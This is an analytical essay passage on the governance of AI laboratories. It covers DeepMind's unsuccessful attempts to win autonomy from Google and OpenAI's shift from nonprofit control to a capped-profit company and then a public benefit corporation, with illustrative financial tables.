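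Mike Bracken, a member of DeepMind Health's review panel, asked Suleyman to give the panel the powers of non-executive directors. Several people told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed at the idea and that Bracken resigned in December 2017, believing the panel was mostly for show. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. If the story is true, Suleyman refused his own reviewers much the same powers he was asking Google to give outside directors.

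### When the talks ended

Mallaby's account follows the negotiations only to 2019, while Olson reported that they ended two years later. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), an extract from her article, describes a video call in April 2021 on which Hassabis told staff the effort was over.

Both accounts can be right if the ambitious deal fell through in 2018 and talks on a more modest one continued. Singh, summarising Olson, lists a partial spin-out among the options DeepMind put forward, and this was less than the founders had announced at Aviemore. Olson also reported that DeepMind registered new British companies in 2019 to prepare for a separation, and that the talks gained momentum in 2020, after Suleyman had left. TIME describes a failed bid for autonomy "in 2021", the year in which an effort begun much earlier failed.

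Hodson's article is less useful as a check on Mallaby because it does not mention the planned separation, even though Hodson spoke to 25 people in 2019 and DeepMind had told its staff about the plan in 2017. He did find the same strain between the two companies and wrote that the question of control was "coming to a crunch point".

### What $5bn and $15bn would have bought

In 2017 DeepMind lost £302m after billing other Alphabet companies £54m for its services, so it cost about £356m to run, or $460m at that year's exchange rate. (Hodson gives a slightly smaller loss of £282m.)

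DeepMind's loss reached £477m in 2019, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, so losses had grown by about a quarter a year. If running costs had grown at the same rate from $460m a year, the laboratory would have spent the whole $5bn before the end of the sixth year and needed $15.3bn over ten years. The 2018 term sheet offered almost exactly that ten-year total, so it was a serious offer that could have funded a decade of rapid growth by the standards of the time.

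The funding would later have looked small, at about 2% of what Mallaby thinks OpenAI needs before it breaks even. An independent DeepMind that wanted to stay at the frontier would probably have had to ask Google for more money before the ten years were up.

The two sums also carried different risks. The founders had a commitment for only $1bn of the $5bn, but Google could not have taken the money away once they had raised it. The $15bn depended on Google continuing to pay. If Google had paid in equal instalments of $1.5bn a year, it would have taken three years and four months to pay $5bn. If the first payment had been certain, and there had then been a fixed chance each year that Google would stop for good, the expected total would have exceeded $5bn as long as that chance was below about 29%. The founders may have thought Google more reliable than that and still have disliked depending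 on the company they wanted to restrain.

### DeepMind's success weakened its position

British law normally gives an employer the patents and copyright in what its employees create as part of their work. DeepMind's researchers could have resigned, but they would have left behind their code, their data and Google's computers. The 2014 agreement limited what Google could do with AGI, but Hodson did not suggest that it let the founders take DeepMind's existing technology elsewhere.

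Leaving would also have cost the founders money. Part of the sale price was an earn-out, which sellers receive only after staying for an agreed time. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100m, and a source told him that Alphabet had pushed the founders' earn-outs back by two years. Hodson doubted that money would decide the matter for Hassabis. He thought Hassabis had leverage because many employees were more loyal to him than to Google, and Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. This may be why Google kept talking for so long.

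A simple model shows how this leverage could fade. Suppose that Google would keep 80% of the value it gets from DeepMind's work under an exclusive licence, so it would lose 20% by letting the laboratory go. If Google refuses, its expected loss is the chance that the founders leave multiplied by the share of the value they would take with them. In the table, the 2014 value is the sale price, and the other values and all the percentages are invented.

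| Year | Value to Google | Cost of letting go | Chance of a walkout × share lost | Expected cost of refusing | Google's gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $600m | $120m | 50% × 80% = 40% | $240m | −$120m |
| 2017 | $5bn | $1bn | 25% × 50% = 12.5% | $625m | $375m |
| 2021 | $20bn | $4bn | 20% × 25% = 5% | $1bn | $3bn |

In 2014 Google does better by conceding, because the founders can refuse to sell and DeepMind is worth little without them. By 2017 Google does better by refusing, but DeepMind could persuade it to concede by offering licence terms worth another $375m. By 2021 DeepMind would have to offer $3bn, and its only money comes from Google. Half of that $3bn is due to the weakened threat of a walkout, since Google would gain only $1.5bn by refusing if a walkout still put 12.5% of the value at risk.

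Both changes come from DeepMind's success. Better research makes the laboratory more valuable to Google, and a larger staff with well-developed code can manage better without its founders. So a laboratory that waits until its technology is important before asking for independence may ask too late. In this model, Google would have let DeepMind go in 2021 only if it had expected to lose more than a fifth of the laboratory's value, for example through a 50% chance of a walkout that destroyed half of it.

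### Nobody at Google could settle the matter alone

Larry Page, Google's other founder, ran Alphabet until 2019 and was sympathetic. Hodson called him the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss and wrote that Page had once said he built Google solely to found an AI company. But a term sheet that satisfied one leader could still fail with another. Pichai ran the business that used DeepMind's research, and Brin objected to outside directors. Ruth Porat, the finance chief, had a reputation for cutting loss-making projects, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated".

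In December 2019 Pichai, already chief executive of Google, replaced Page as chief executive of Alphabet. That made it clearer who could give approval, but Pichai had objected in November 2016. Two days after the leadership change, Suleyman announced that he was moving to Google.

Delay also hurt DeepMind more than Google. Google stayed in control as long as there was no deal, while Hassabis had to run the laboratory and negotiate its future at the same time. He had no deputy who could take over the talks with the same authority, but Google had whole departments of lawyers and finance staff. A long negotiation like this can wear down a subsidiary's managers even if nobody at the parent company intends it to.

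Alphabet's directors would also have had to approve a deal, and they owed their duties to Alphabet and its shareholders. When an American company spins out a unit, it often gives its shareholders shares in the new company. When eBay spun out PayPal in 2015, it gave its shareholders one PayPal share for every eBay share they held, so they still owned both businesses. A global interest company would have had no shares to give Alphabet's shareholders, so the directors would have had to explain why a licence was worth as much as owning DeepMind.

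Courts in Delaware, where Alphabet is incorporated, rarely second-guess a board's business judgement. The directors could have argued that the deal would keep DeepMind's researchers working for Google's benefit. Arguing that AGI was too important for one company to own would have been riskier. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a defence that craigslist's founders had set up to protect the classified-advertising site's community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. Because Page and Brin held most of Alphabet's votes, other shareholders could not have replaced the board, but they could have sued it.

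DeepMind spent £200m on staff in 2017, more than half its total costs. Independence would also have ended employees' pay in Google shares, so those who supported the founders' aims might still have preferred to stay with Google.

Even Google has since found it harder to compete for researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data firm Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers through public information. In 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was roughly 2 to 1. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1. Current and former staff attributed the departures to low morale, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, among other reasons. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet listed on a stock exchange, and their shares could multiply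 in value, which Google's are unlikely to do.

### Google's case for keeping DeepMind

According to Olson, Google told DeepMind that nonprofit status did not make sense given how much money Google had put in. In 2017 and 2019 alone, DeepMind lost £779m, about twice what Google had paid for it. Google had covered its losses for years and received little revenue in return, and the founders were asking it to give up ownership just as the research was becoming useful.

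The money Google had already spent is the weaker part of its argument for keeping DeepMind. Google could not recover that money either way, and an exclusive licence would still have given it the products. The stronger part is the bargain the founders made in 2014, when they gave up ownership in return for Google's price and its computers, and early investors earned a 5,000% return. Google had kept paying since then, so it had some right to expect the founders not to reopen the sale. The founders could answer that Google had also made promises in 2014, and that the Ethics Board had not become the check they expected.

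Google did turn out to need DeepMind's research. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. In 2026 Hassabis called DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google" in a memo that Google published. That year the Gemini app, which runs on DeepMind's models, had more than 950 million monthly users. A licence could have covered finished research, but it would have been clumsy for a product that engineers on both sides had to change every week.

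Independence might also have worsened the competition between laboratories. Google had a second AI research group, Google Brain, which it would have kept if DeepMind had left. Google and DeepMind might have cooperated under a licence, but if they had fallen out, another frontier laboratory would have been racing the others. DeepMind's founders would have replied that their laboratory was the most likely to slow down.

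DeepMind depended on Google to keep its autonomy, but it did not complain in public. After Olson's article appeared in 2021, a spokesperson said the company had explored different structures with Alphabet and still had "operational autonomy".

### The merger and the weapons pledge

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that the merger would speed up progress and help them develop more capable AI safely. Alba and Love reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023) that Alphabet was also taking DeepMind out of Other Bets because other Alphabet businesses were integrating its technology. DeepMind could no longer present itself as a separate venture that Alphabet might one day release.

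Hassabis may have been less positive in private. Insiders told The Information that he was frustrated by the focus on commercial products and had considered leaving before the merger, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*. He stayed and led the combined laboratory for more than three years.

The promise about weapons did not last. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google published AI Principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. TIME reported that these principles, which Google could rewrite, replaced DeepMind's Ethics Board, the founders' private safeguard. In 2024 DeepMind employees circulated a letter about Google's military contracts. Three months later, four people told TIME that Google had done nothing the employees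 had asked for.

Google deleted the commitment on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and Hassabis and another executive signed the blog post explaining its new approach. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Some London staff began a union drive in May, and Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June.

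"Any lawful government purpose" seems incompatible with a promise that the military would never use DeepMind's technology, but nobody independent could enforce that promise. If Google made the promise to DeepMind as a company, DeepMind could have sued only if Google, its parent, allowed it. The founders could have complained publicly or resigned, but Suleyman had already left, and Hassabis had put his name to the new policy. Staff still had petitions and a union, but Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service instead.

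### August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai and works in California. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind.

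Some engineers saw this as the end of DeepMind's separate identity. They told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters, and one called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* offers a more personal explanation, citing a Semafor report that Hassabis had handed over daily operations about a year earlier, found management unfulfilling and was not forced out.

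The legal position hardly changed, since Google already held every vote that mattered. But DeepMind lost its own chief executive, who could argue its case with Google. Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory he spent years trying to make independent, though he may have gained influence over Alphabet as a whole.

Jeff Dean's departure, announced the same day, went more smoothly than anything the founders had attempted. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google said the two moves were unconnected. Dean's new PBC, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Three other prominent Google researchers joined him. He told the New York Times that outside a public company they might make decisions "not necessarily" in the company's purest financial interests,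 which is close to what DeepMind's founders had wanted.

Google had much less to lose this time. Dean and his colleagues were starting a new company, so Google kept Gemini and the staff who build it. It also received equity in the new company, whereas the deal DeepMind's founders wanted would have taken an existing laboratory out of Google's ownership. For researchers who want to leave a for-profit parent, starting again with the parent as an investor seems much easier than taking the laboratory with them. But Google can influence the new company through its investment and its computers.

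A few weeks later Google moved a team of about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and the trade newspaper DIGITIMES also reported the plan in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Google did not deny the move and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to inform safety, according to a statement reported by Blueprint for Free Speech in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

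The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Some members feared losing access to Gemini's developers and asked to move to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Helen King, a Google executive, promised that the team would keep its access, computing power and headcount, according to Darth Sahara's article *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. If it does, the move may do little harm to the testing. DeepMind also still has its own safety researchers.

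Google had given the opposite reason for an earlier move, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* (2024) that it was transferring responsible-AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Either arrangement may be sensible, but Google could choose between them without outside consent. Under the founders' plan, the safety staff of an independent DeepMind would have answered to a board that Google did not control.

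## Nonprofit control over a profit-making company: OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 with the independence that DeepMind's founders were hoping to get from Google. It had no shareholders or parent company, and its stated purpose was to benefit the public. Within a few years it needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors, and put the nonprofit in charge of it. The nonprofit still chooses the company's directors, but it has given up most of its claim on very large profits, and its one attempt to overrule the chief executive failed within a week.

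### A laboratory without shareholders

Delaware received OpenAI's certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015. The certificate, which OpenAI (2017) included in a filing with California's charity registry, created a "non-stock corporation", roughly the American equivalent of a company limited by guarantee. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* describes the original purpose as making research findings public and free of royalties. The articles now commit the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and rule out "the private gain of any person", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by former OpenAI employees, academics and others against the company's later restructuring plans.

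Unlike the charter that DeepMind's founders planned, this purpose has an outside enforcer. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state. In OpenAI's case the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI has its headquarters in California, whose attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

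By 2017 OpenAI's leaders agreed that they needed a profit-making arm to pay for computers, but disagreed about who should control it. Elon Musk, who had given $38m, wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. In September 2017 the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They reminded him that he had helped start OpenAI because he feared Hassabis would get that kind of power. The email, which became public in later litigation, also asked Sam Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive.

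Musk then suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board in 2018, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The dispute was about one person holding the votes, and nobody objected to outside investors. A nonprofit board offered a way to raise money without giving any founder or investor a majority.

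### The capped-profit company

The company that OpenAI set up in 2019 capped investors' profits and left everything above the caps to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to offer later investors less. Microsoft put in $1bn in 2019 and more than $13bn by 2024. The Conversation reports that Microsoft could earn up to 100 times its initial investment but received no seat on the nonprofit's board.

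The rules were also meant to keep financial interests from influencing the board. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments in the spirit of a donation.

With returns capped at 100 times the investment, an investor who put in $1bn could receive at most $100bn. If that investor's share of the profits came to $150bn, the nonprofit would receive the other $50bn.

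When the cap takes effect depends on when the investor bought. Ignoring dilution (the shrinking of a stake when the company issues new shares), someone who invests at a valuation of *V₀* has made *V/V₀* times their money once the company is worth *V*, so a cap of *m* times takes effect when *V* exceeds *m* × *V₀*. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reported the latest valuation as $1.25tn, citing unnamed sources. At that valuation, a 100-times cap would take effect on paper for people who invested when OpenAI was worth less than $12.5bn (a hundredth of $1.25tn), or less than $6.25bn if dilution had halved their stakes.

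| Investment | Most it could return at 100 times | Value of OpenAI at which the cap would bind |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn that still commands 8% of the company | $100bn | $1.25tn |
| Microsoft's $13bn, for 27% | $1.3tn | $4.8tn |
| $1bn invested at the March 2026 valuation of $852bn | $100bn | $85tn |
| $1bn invested at $1.25tn | $100bn | $125tn |

The Microsoft row is a high estimate, since it applies the 100-times limit to all of Microsoft's money. The same limit would barely constrain the investors of 2026, because OpenAI would have to be worth about as much as the world produces in a year before they reached it. A cap of five times would bind the last investor in the table once OpenAI was worth $6.25tn. So a capped-profit company has to lower the multiple sharply as it grows, and offer investors worse terms just when it needs the most money.

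The cap also limited OpenAI's payouts but not the paper value of a stake, and OpenAI had no profits to distribute. Even in the third quarter of 2026, after it had abolished the cap, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn on revenue of about $10bn, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Meanwhile the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51m in 2018 to $3.3m in 2019, according to tax filings cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned that these filings are a poor measure of how far OpenAI pursued its charitable mission, since the company was meant to pursue it too. But the nonprofit's directors now had hardly any staff of their own to help them supervise a fast-growing business.

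### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members voted to remove him: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them but gave no examples. Legally they needed nobody else's consent. Microsoft, which had invested billions, heard the news only shortly before the public did.

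The people who opposed the decision had no votes, but they could leave. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, also signed. Many employees had money at stake too, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a valuation of roughly $86bn, and that sale would have collapsed along with the company.

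Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair.

The directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive but could not make the researchers work for his successor. If they had held firm, most of the staff would probably have continued the same research at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology. Toner reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if the research had ended with the company. But because the research would probably have continued under a for-profit parent with no duty to that mission, even a director who thought Altman unsafe had a reason to take him back.

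Microsoft could give OpenAI's staff both code and computers, whereas DeepMind's founders would have had to leave theirs behind. The shares that OpenAI used to attract researchers also gave them a reason to side with Altman, who looked much more likely than the board to make those shares valuable.

The episode is a limited test of nonprofit control because the board handled it badly, dismissing a popular leader without giving his staff any evidence. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. If a future board showed employees that a model was dangerous, more of them might take its side, though they would still have shares to protect and job offers from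 rivals.

OpenAI has since changed the rule for dismissing its chief executive. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, said that dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The new rule would make it harder for a divided board to dismiss Altman. If the company had nine non-employee directors, for example, dismissal would take six votes instead of five. The rule would not have prevented his dismissal in 2023, when all three non-employee directors voted against him.

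### The plan to remove the nonprofit

Investors soon pressed OpenAI to adopt a more conventional structure. The Conversation reports that in late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6bn that would become debt unless the company converted to a structure with uncapped shares. OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The nonprofit would have become a charity working in areas such as health care and education.

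Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, hired a financial adviser and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder of the public benefit corporation (PBC).

The old subsidiary's operating agreement put the charitable mission above everything else, but the directors of a Delaware PBC must balance its mission against shareholders' returns unless its certificate of incorporation changes their duties. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit could therefore appoint every director without any of them having a legal duty to put the mission first.

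The attorneys general partly closed the gap before allowing the deal to proceed. OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, which replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

| | 2019 structure | First plan, 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit | Shareholders and the directors they elect | The nonprofit, through a special class of stock |
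| What directors must put first | The mission | Nothing, they balance mission and returns | The mission on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | A stake still to be negotiated | About 26%, plus a warrant |

### The attorneys general's conditions

The main source for these terms is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which neither side can end without the other's written consent. The nonprofit holds Class N common stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain notes that this power is not exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director, though the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

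The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or issue more Class N stock. With some exceptions, it needs approval to create other shares that can vote on directors. Without that last rule, the company could outvote the nonprofit by creating a new class of shares.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the launch example at the start, ordinary directors could have weighed the owners' $20bn gain against the risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. They can still consider what users gain from a new system, because the mission is to benefit humanity. A director who expects the system to speed up medical research could therefore vote in good faith to launch it.

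The memorandum does not define a safety issue. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon clearly raises one. It is less clear whether the rule covers advertising in ChatGPT, or a choice between spending $1bn on testing or on a new product. The directors are the first to decide whether such a question is a safety issue, and if they treat it as commercial, they may take shareholders' returns into account. This is the same problem as the ash content in Hart's coal contract.

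A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board has the most direct power. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

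The safeguards on board membership are weaker. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no compromising interests, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board. The rest could sit on both. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and said the nonprofit's directors largely deferred to Altman. If six of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the company's board, the nonprofit could overrule the company only if some of those six voted against a decision they had probably helped to make. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to receive annual training on their separate duties.

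The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This access could make up for the nonprofit's lack of staff, although employees lent by the company might hesitate to criticise it.

California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the proposal. The memorandum does not give him a veto, so he would have to persuade the nonprofit or go to court to stop a change. He can also meet the company's senior staff every quarter. The effectiveness of this oversight therefore depends largely on whether his office keeps monitoring the company after news coverage of the deal ends.

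### What the Foundation gave up

Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth $135bn, and the Foundation's stake was worth $130bn, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The Foundation held about 26%, which left about 47% for employees and other investors. These figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500bn.

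The Foundation exchanged a claim on profits that might never have arrived for a stake it could sell or borrow against, but it lost almost all the profit beyond the caps. The comparison below assumes that the caps totalled $1.3tn, the most that Microsoft's $13bn could have earned at 100 times, and that the nonprofit would have been paid only after investors reached them. It ignores dilution and the warrant.

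| Total value to share out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25tn | Nothing | $325bn |
| $1.76tn | $0.46tn | $0.46tn |
| $5tn | $3.7tn | $1.3tn |
| $20tn | $18.7tn | $5.2tn |

Below about $1.76tn, the Foundation is better off with ordinary shares than under the cap. Above that it does worse, and the gap grows with OpenAI's success. But the founders designed the cap so that if AGI made one company enormously rich, most of the money would go to a charity. The 2025 deal gives the Foundation more if AI turns out to be an ordinary but very large business, and much less if AI transforms the economy.

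The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, restores part of this loss. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If the company issued no new shares, a tenfold rise from $500bn would make it worth $5tn. To give the Foundation what the caps would have given it at a $20tn valuation, the warrant would have to raise its stake from 26% to more than 93%.

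OpenAI can reasonably reply that a capped company might never have become so valuable. Investors in 2024 had attached conditions to their money, and in December 2025 SoftBank completed a $41bn investment under the new terms. A quarter of a company that can pay for its computers may be worth more than nearly all of one that cannot. Still, replacing the 100-times cap with a higher one, or one that rose slowly over time, would have kept some of the public's claim on an extreme success.

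The nonprofit also lost the power to decide alone when OpenAI has reached AGI. Under the earlier agreement with Microsoft, such a decision by the nonprofit's board would effectively have ended the partnership. An independent panel of experts must now verify any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel does so or until 2030, whichever comes first, and Fortune reports that it keeps access to the technology, including AGI, through 2032. The panel is a sensible guard against an opportunistic declaration, but the nonprofit can no longer cut Microsoft off from AGI on its own.

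### Primacy or illusion

Jennings said her conditions would ensure the "ongoing primacy" of the nonprofit's safety mission throughout OpenAI. In comments reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He argued that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

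Taken literally, Weissman's claim overlooks 2023, when the nonprofit did try to impose its judgement. But the outcome supports his argument, since most of the directors who tried lost their seats and the chief executive kept his job. The attorneys general could specify who appoints the board and what it must consider, as the Delaware Department of Justice did at some length, but they could not make researchers stay after an unpopular decision.

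The Foundation also has a financial reason to be lenient with the company. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2bn in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8bn in shares, according to a tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If the committee halted a release and the share price fell by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14bn on its equity alone. That loss would reduce the money for its charitable work, not its directors' own wealth. A well-meaning director might find this harder to ignore than a personal loss, because money for curing diseases also serves humanity.

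More than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition concerned about the use of charitable assets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* found that nonprofit leaders and watchdogs were most alarmed by how closely the Foundation's governance is tied to the business.

A smaller dispute concerns the mission's wording. OpenAI's tax form for 2023 included a mission statement that referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024 left out "safely", which a scholar of nonprofit accountability writing in The Conversation considered a significant shift. The legal effect is probably small, since the certificate of incorporation defines the mission and the 2025 conditions deal with safety directly, but the deletion is odd when two attorneys general are asking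 for promises about safety.

The clearest evidence for Jennings's reading would be a case in which management wanted to release a model, the committee refused, and the company obeyed. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a release settles the question only if management had wanted to go ahead. The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. In September 2026, when the first report was nearly due, Not For Private Gain (2026) set out what it should contain so that outsiders could judge OpenAI's progress.

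### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit. He demanded up to $134bn and the removal of Altman and Brockman. A ruling in his favour could have undone much of the restructuring, or at least settled how far a charity may go in creating private wealth.

The court did not decide that question. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its advisory verdict. His three claims had cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, and the jury decided that any harm had occurred before those dates. The jurors answered only questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The court also dismissed the claims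 against Microsoft.

OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations came without conditions and that he had once proposed a for-profit structure, provided he controlled it. In June, *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported that Musk had announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and that his lawyer had confirmed the plan. A case that Musk's company xAI took to the same court that summer concerns trade secrets, not OpenAI's mission.

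The verdict shows how hard it is to enforce a mission that a company abandons gradually, if at all. By the earliest cut-off date, in August 2021, OpenAI had a capped-profit subsidiary and one large investor, and ChatGPT did not exist. A donor who sued then could have shown little harm, but waiting for clearer evidence risked missing the deadline. Attorneys general can intervene before a transaction closes, as they did in 2025, so they remain more practical enforcers than donors.

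### Selling shares to the public

Altman said on the day of the recapitalisation that a stock market listing was OpenAI's most likely path. The company filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026. It had raised more than $185bn since its founding and was still far from profitable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026).

In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Safety may not be the whole explanation. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date (Financial Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*). OpenAI turned to private investors instead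 and raised about $15bn in November, half of what it had first sought.

Amazon agreed in March 2026 to invest $50bn in OpenAI, but $35bn of that depends on the company either listing its shares or reaching AGI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Directors who postponed a listing until they trusted their safety measures would also be postponing that $35bn.

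When OpenAI sells new shares, the Foundation's part of the profits falls. If all of the $122bn OpenAI raised in March and the $15bn it raised in November came from selling new shares, and the Foundation bought none, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%. At the November valuation, that stake would still be worth $275bn.

A listing would not by itself reduce the Foundation's control, because its Class N stock carries the right to appoint directors, however small its other holdings become. Ordinary shareholders could sell their shares in protest, but they could not elect a new board. The memorandum makes an exception for some issues of Class B stock, which suggests its holders have some vote on directors, perhaps only on removing them. The prospectus is confidential, so investors do not yet know exactly what rights the listed shares would carry.

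Public trading would still put more pressure on the directors. The share price would react within minutes to each delayed model, and employees who held shares would see how much money the committee's decisions lost them. The Foundation could reduce its exposure by selling most of its ordinary shares and keeping the Class N stock. It would then control the company with much less to lose from stopping a launch, provided that the final share terms did not require a minimum holding. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N stock. That would amount to a change of control, so California's attorney general would probably receive 21 days' notice, but the ordinary shareholders would then have a strong claim to choose the company's board.

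## Votes separated from profits: Anthropic's trust and founder share

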